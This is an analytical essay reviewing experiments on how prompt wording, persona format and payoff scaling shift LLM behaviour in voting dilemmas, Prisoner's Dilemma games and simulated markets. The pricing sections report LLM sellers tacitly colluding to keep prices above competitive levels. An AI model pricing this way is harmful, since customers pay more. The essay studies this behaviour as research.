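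Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone picks A, and A is always safe for the voter. Picking B helps only if it gives B enough votes to save the people who picked it. A voter who cares about others therefore has to guess what they will pick, and the wording is evidence about that. If everyone reads that A-voters will survive, most will probably pick A, and a vote for B is likely to be fatal and useless. If everyone reads that a majority for B saves everyone, many may pick B, which gives others a reason to join them.

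The 64.5-point shift is therefore good evidence that wording can decide the result of a vote among models, but weaker evidence that the models reasoned badly. A tester could ask each model what share of people it expects to pick B. If that estimate stayed the same under both descriptions while the votes changed, expectations wouldn't explain the shift.

Reasoning seems to reduce the effect. The share picking B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% among replies with visible reasoning, and from 5.4% to 81.1% among the rest. The two groups came from different mixes of models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

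### Persona format, moral wording and history

In their audit of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues varied three parts of the prompt separately. Players scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. Each game lasted ten rounds, with 30 runs per condition, mostly on GPT-5.2.

They first gave the model a persona, a description of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a list or a table. Against a program that always cooperated, players with the table earned 2.00 points a round more than players with the paragraph. A player earns 3 points a round against this program by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so players with the table must have defected every time and players with the paragraph must have cooperated every time. Players with the list earned 1.46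 points a round less than those with the table, so they defected in 27% of rounds.

When both players had the same persona format, models given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than models given the paragraph. A slight readiness to defect can grow over ten rounds, because each defection gives the other player a reason to retaliate. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a test using only DeepSeek would have missed the effect.

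Ye and colleagues also rewrote the game instructions in neutral, moral and risk-related terms, leaving the payoffs unchanged. The moral version produced the most cooperation, which raised the average earnings of pairs of models. This is less surprising than the effect of the persona format, because moral language gives a player a reason to consider the other's payoff, whereas a table gives it no reason to play differently.

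Changing how the record of earlier rounds was formatted made little difference. Most shifts in cooperation were below 10 points, and most shifts in payoff were below 0.2 points a round. But this test used only the paragraph persona, and pairs of GPT-5.2 players given that persona cooperated at least 76% of the time. A strong tendency to cooperate is harder to overturn than a weak one, so the format might matter more with another persona.

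Some broad patterns survive changes to the prompt. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and badly in games like Battle of the Sexes, and that these patterns were stable across robustness checks. Such a pattern can hold even if the exact cooperation rate depends on the prompt.

### The size of the payoffs

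Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change any best response, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether LLM agents do this in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma presented as a criminal interrogation. In the original game, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

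They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. "Small penalties" are those multiplied by 0.01 or 0.1, where no penalty exceeds 1.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Effect of "cooperative", small penalties | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
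|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

In all five models, cooperation rates changed by more than chance would explain, though Claude's changed by only 8 points. The changes often went in opposite directions, so the average over the five moved by just 15 points. Most of the large changes occurred at the small end of the scale. The experiment can't show whether models respond to small amounts or to decimals.

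Grok and GPT cooperated less when the penalties were smallest, and Grok defected most of the time at that level. A player with a fixed reason to cooperate, such as a dislike of betraying a partner, might sensibly treat tiny penalties differently, but it should cooperate most when they are smallest, because that reason would carry more weight when little was at stake.

The personas had an even odder effect, since all five models cooperated more as selfish players when the penalties were small. The interrogation story may partly explain this, because a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. That would fit Qwen and Grok, which reversed the instruction throughout, but it doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed it only for small penalties.

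Han and colleagues ran the game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The difference between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others. However, the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties but gave the player the goal of maximising its reward, so comparisons with those two languages mix the effect of language with the effect of a confusing goal.

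### Two competing sellers

Setting prices resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because each seller gains by undercutting the other but both earn more if neither does. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied such a market and extended the study in 2026. (All three also worked on EconEvals.) Two sellers, each run by a separate copy of GPT-4, set prices for 300 periods. With the cost of a unit scaled to 1, seller 1 sells

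100 × exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25)/(exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

units at a price of *p*₁ when the other seller charges *p*₂. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither.

If the game lasted one period, the Nash equilibrium price would be 1.47, and each firm would earn a profit of 22.29. An owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. But if one firm charges 1.92, the other can cut its price to 1.65 and earn about 41, leaving its rival with about 20.

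The prompts didn't include the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a computer, and the models couldn't communicate. In each period, a model received its costs, its notes from the previous period, and up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price without a competitor.

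All the prompts gave long-run profit as the top priority and asked the model to explore many pricing strategies. They then continued in one of two ways:

| First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|
| Keep the goal of maximising profit in mind, and take no action that would undermine profitability | Consider risky or aggressive options to gather data |
| | Remember that undercutting the competitor usually sells more |
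| | Settle on a strategy only when confident that it is the most profitable |

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each prompt and averaged the last 50 periods. With the second prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit 28.62, both about halfway between the competitive and single-owner levels. With the first prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to those of a single owner. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, which Fish and colleagues call algorithmic collusion even if the sellers have no agreement.

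When one seller had the first prompt and the other had the second, the seller with the first prompt charged more and earned less. Prices stayed above the competitive level in these markets too.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers or runs. The newer model also set prices above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 never received the second prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether it is sensitive to wording.

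### Fear of a price war

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the models' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. Plans written under the first prompt contained 60% of those 221 sentences, but slightly less than half of all sentences.

This correlation doesn't show that the plans affected the prices, so the researchers ran an experiment. They reset the market to an earlier period, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a new price. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, it fell by 0.038. They erased the notes in both cases, so the difference of 0.077 must come from the sentences.

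This is good evidence that fear of a price war was one cause of the high prices, but the effect is modest. The average price with the second prompt was 0.22 above the competitive level, more than five times the effect of inserting the sentence expressing that fear. The sentence raised prices more with the second prompt (0.058) than with the first (0.020), perhaps because the first had already made the models cautious.

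The sellers also responded to each other's price cuts, but only weakly. With the first prompt, a seller's price fell by 0.103 for every 1.00 its rival had cut in the previous period, and about half of any change in its own price carried over to the next period. A permanent cut by one seller would therefore eventually lower the other's price by 20% of the cut (0.103/(1 − 0.484)). With the second prompt, the figure is 3%.

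Undercutting would still be profitable after such a response. If a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.65, its rival would eventually drop to about 1.87, and the first seller would earn 39 instead of 34. The models may have overestimated the risk that their opponents would start a price war. However, these estimates come mostly from ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Researchers could test this with the same reset method by forcing one seller to make a large cut.

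### Wording or strategy?

Fish and colleagues call the differences between the two prompts seemingly innocuous. Both prompts state the same goal, and the second adds no facts about demand. When asked whether pricing below the competitor would usually lead to more sales, models given either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials.

Still, the prompts give different advice on how to reach the goal. A human manager who read the first might avoid experimenting with low prices, since a failed experiment would reduce profits for a while. One who read the second would be allowed to take that risk and reminded of what undercutting can achieve. The change in prices is therefore partly a response to strategic advice, and it is only weak evidence of sensitivity to wording changes that leave the meaning intact. To separate the causes, a tester would have to add the three pieces of advice one at a time and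 try several paraphrases of each.

The pricing study also includes an auction experiment. Two LLM bidders with the same value for an item repeatedly submitted bids, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. One prompt reminded them that lower bids mean higher profits when they win, and the other that higher bids win more often. Both statements are true, but each emphasizes one side of the trade-off. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6% with the second.

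In another version of the second pricing prompt, the researchers added that earlier profit is always better than later profit. This should have lowered prices by making future retaliation less of a deterrent, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, though the models' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. With only 12 runs and no stated discount rate, the test could have missed a small effect.

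It matters less to a regulator whether the prompts count as two wordings or two strategies, because a shopkeeper with no wish to collude could write either one, and customers would pay more under the first.

### Markets with several models

The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) extended the market to four sellers and combined inexpensive models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All received a shortened form of the first prompt. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33, and a single owner of all four would charge 2.05. On Lee's profit index, 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit under a single owner. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods.

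| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

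The GPT sellers often charged so much that many customers bought nothing, which was bad for both sides. So a negative index doesn't mean that the sellers competed, although a tester who looked only at profits would have thought they had competed fiercely.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to be more profitable than the average of the single-model markets for the same models, but the market with all four models was much less profitable than that average. Most of these differences could be due to chance once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, and the evidence is strongest for the four-model market.

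In the paired markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini kept its prices high while rivals charged slightly less and took its customers. When a rival undercut them after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. This fits the weak retaliation in the two-seller market.

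Lee used a single prompt, so the study doesn't test wording directly, but the opening prices suggest that wording mattered. The prompt limited prices to between 0 and 5, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50, the middle of that range. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and the price stayed there in four of the all-Gemini runs. If the models derived their opening prices from the limits, lowering the upper limit to 4 could change what customers pay for the rest of the run, even though no seller would want to charge close to 4.
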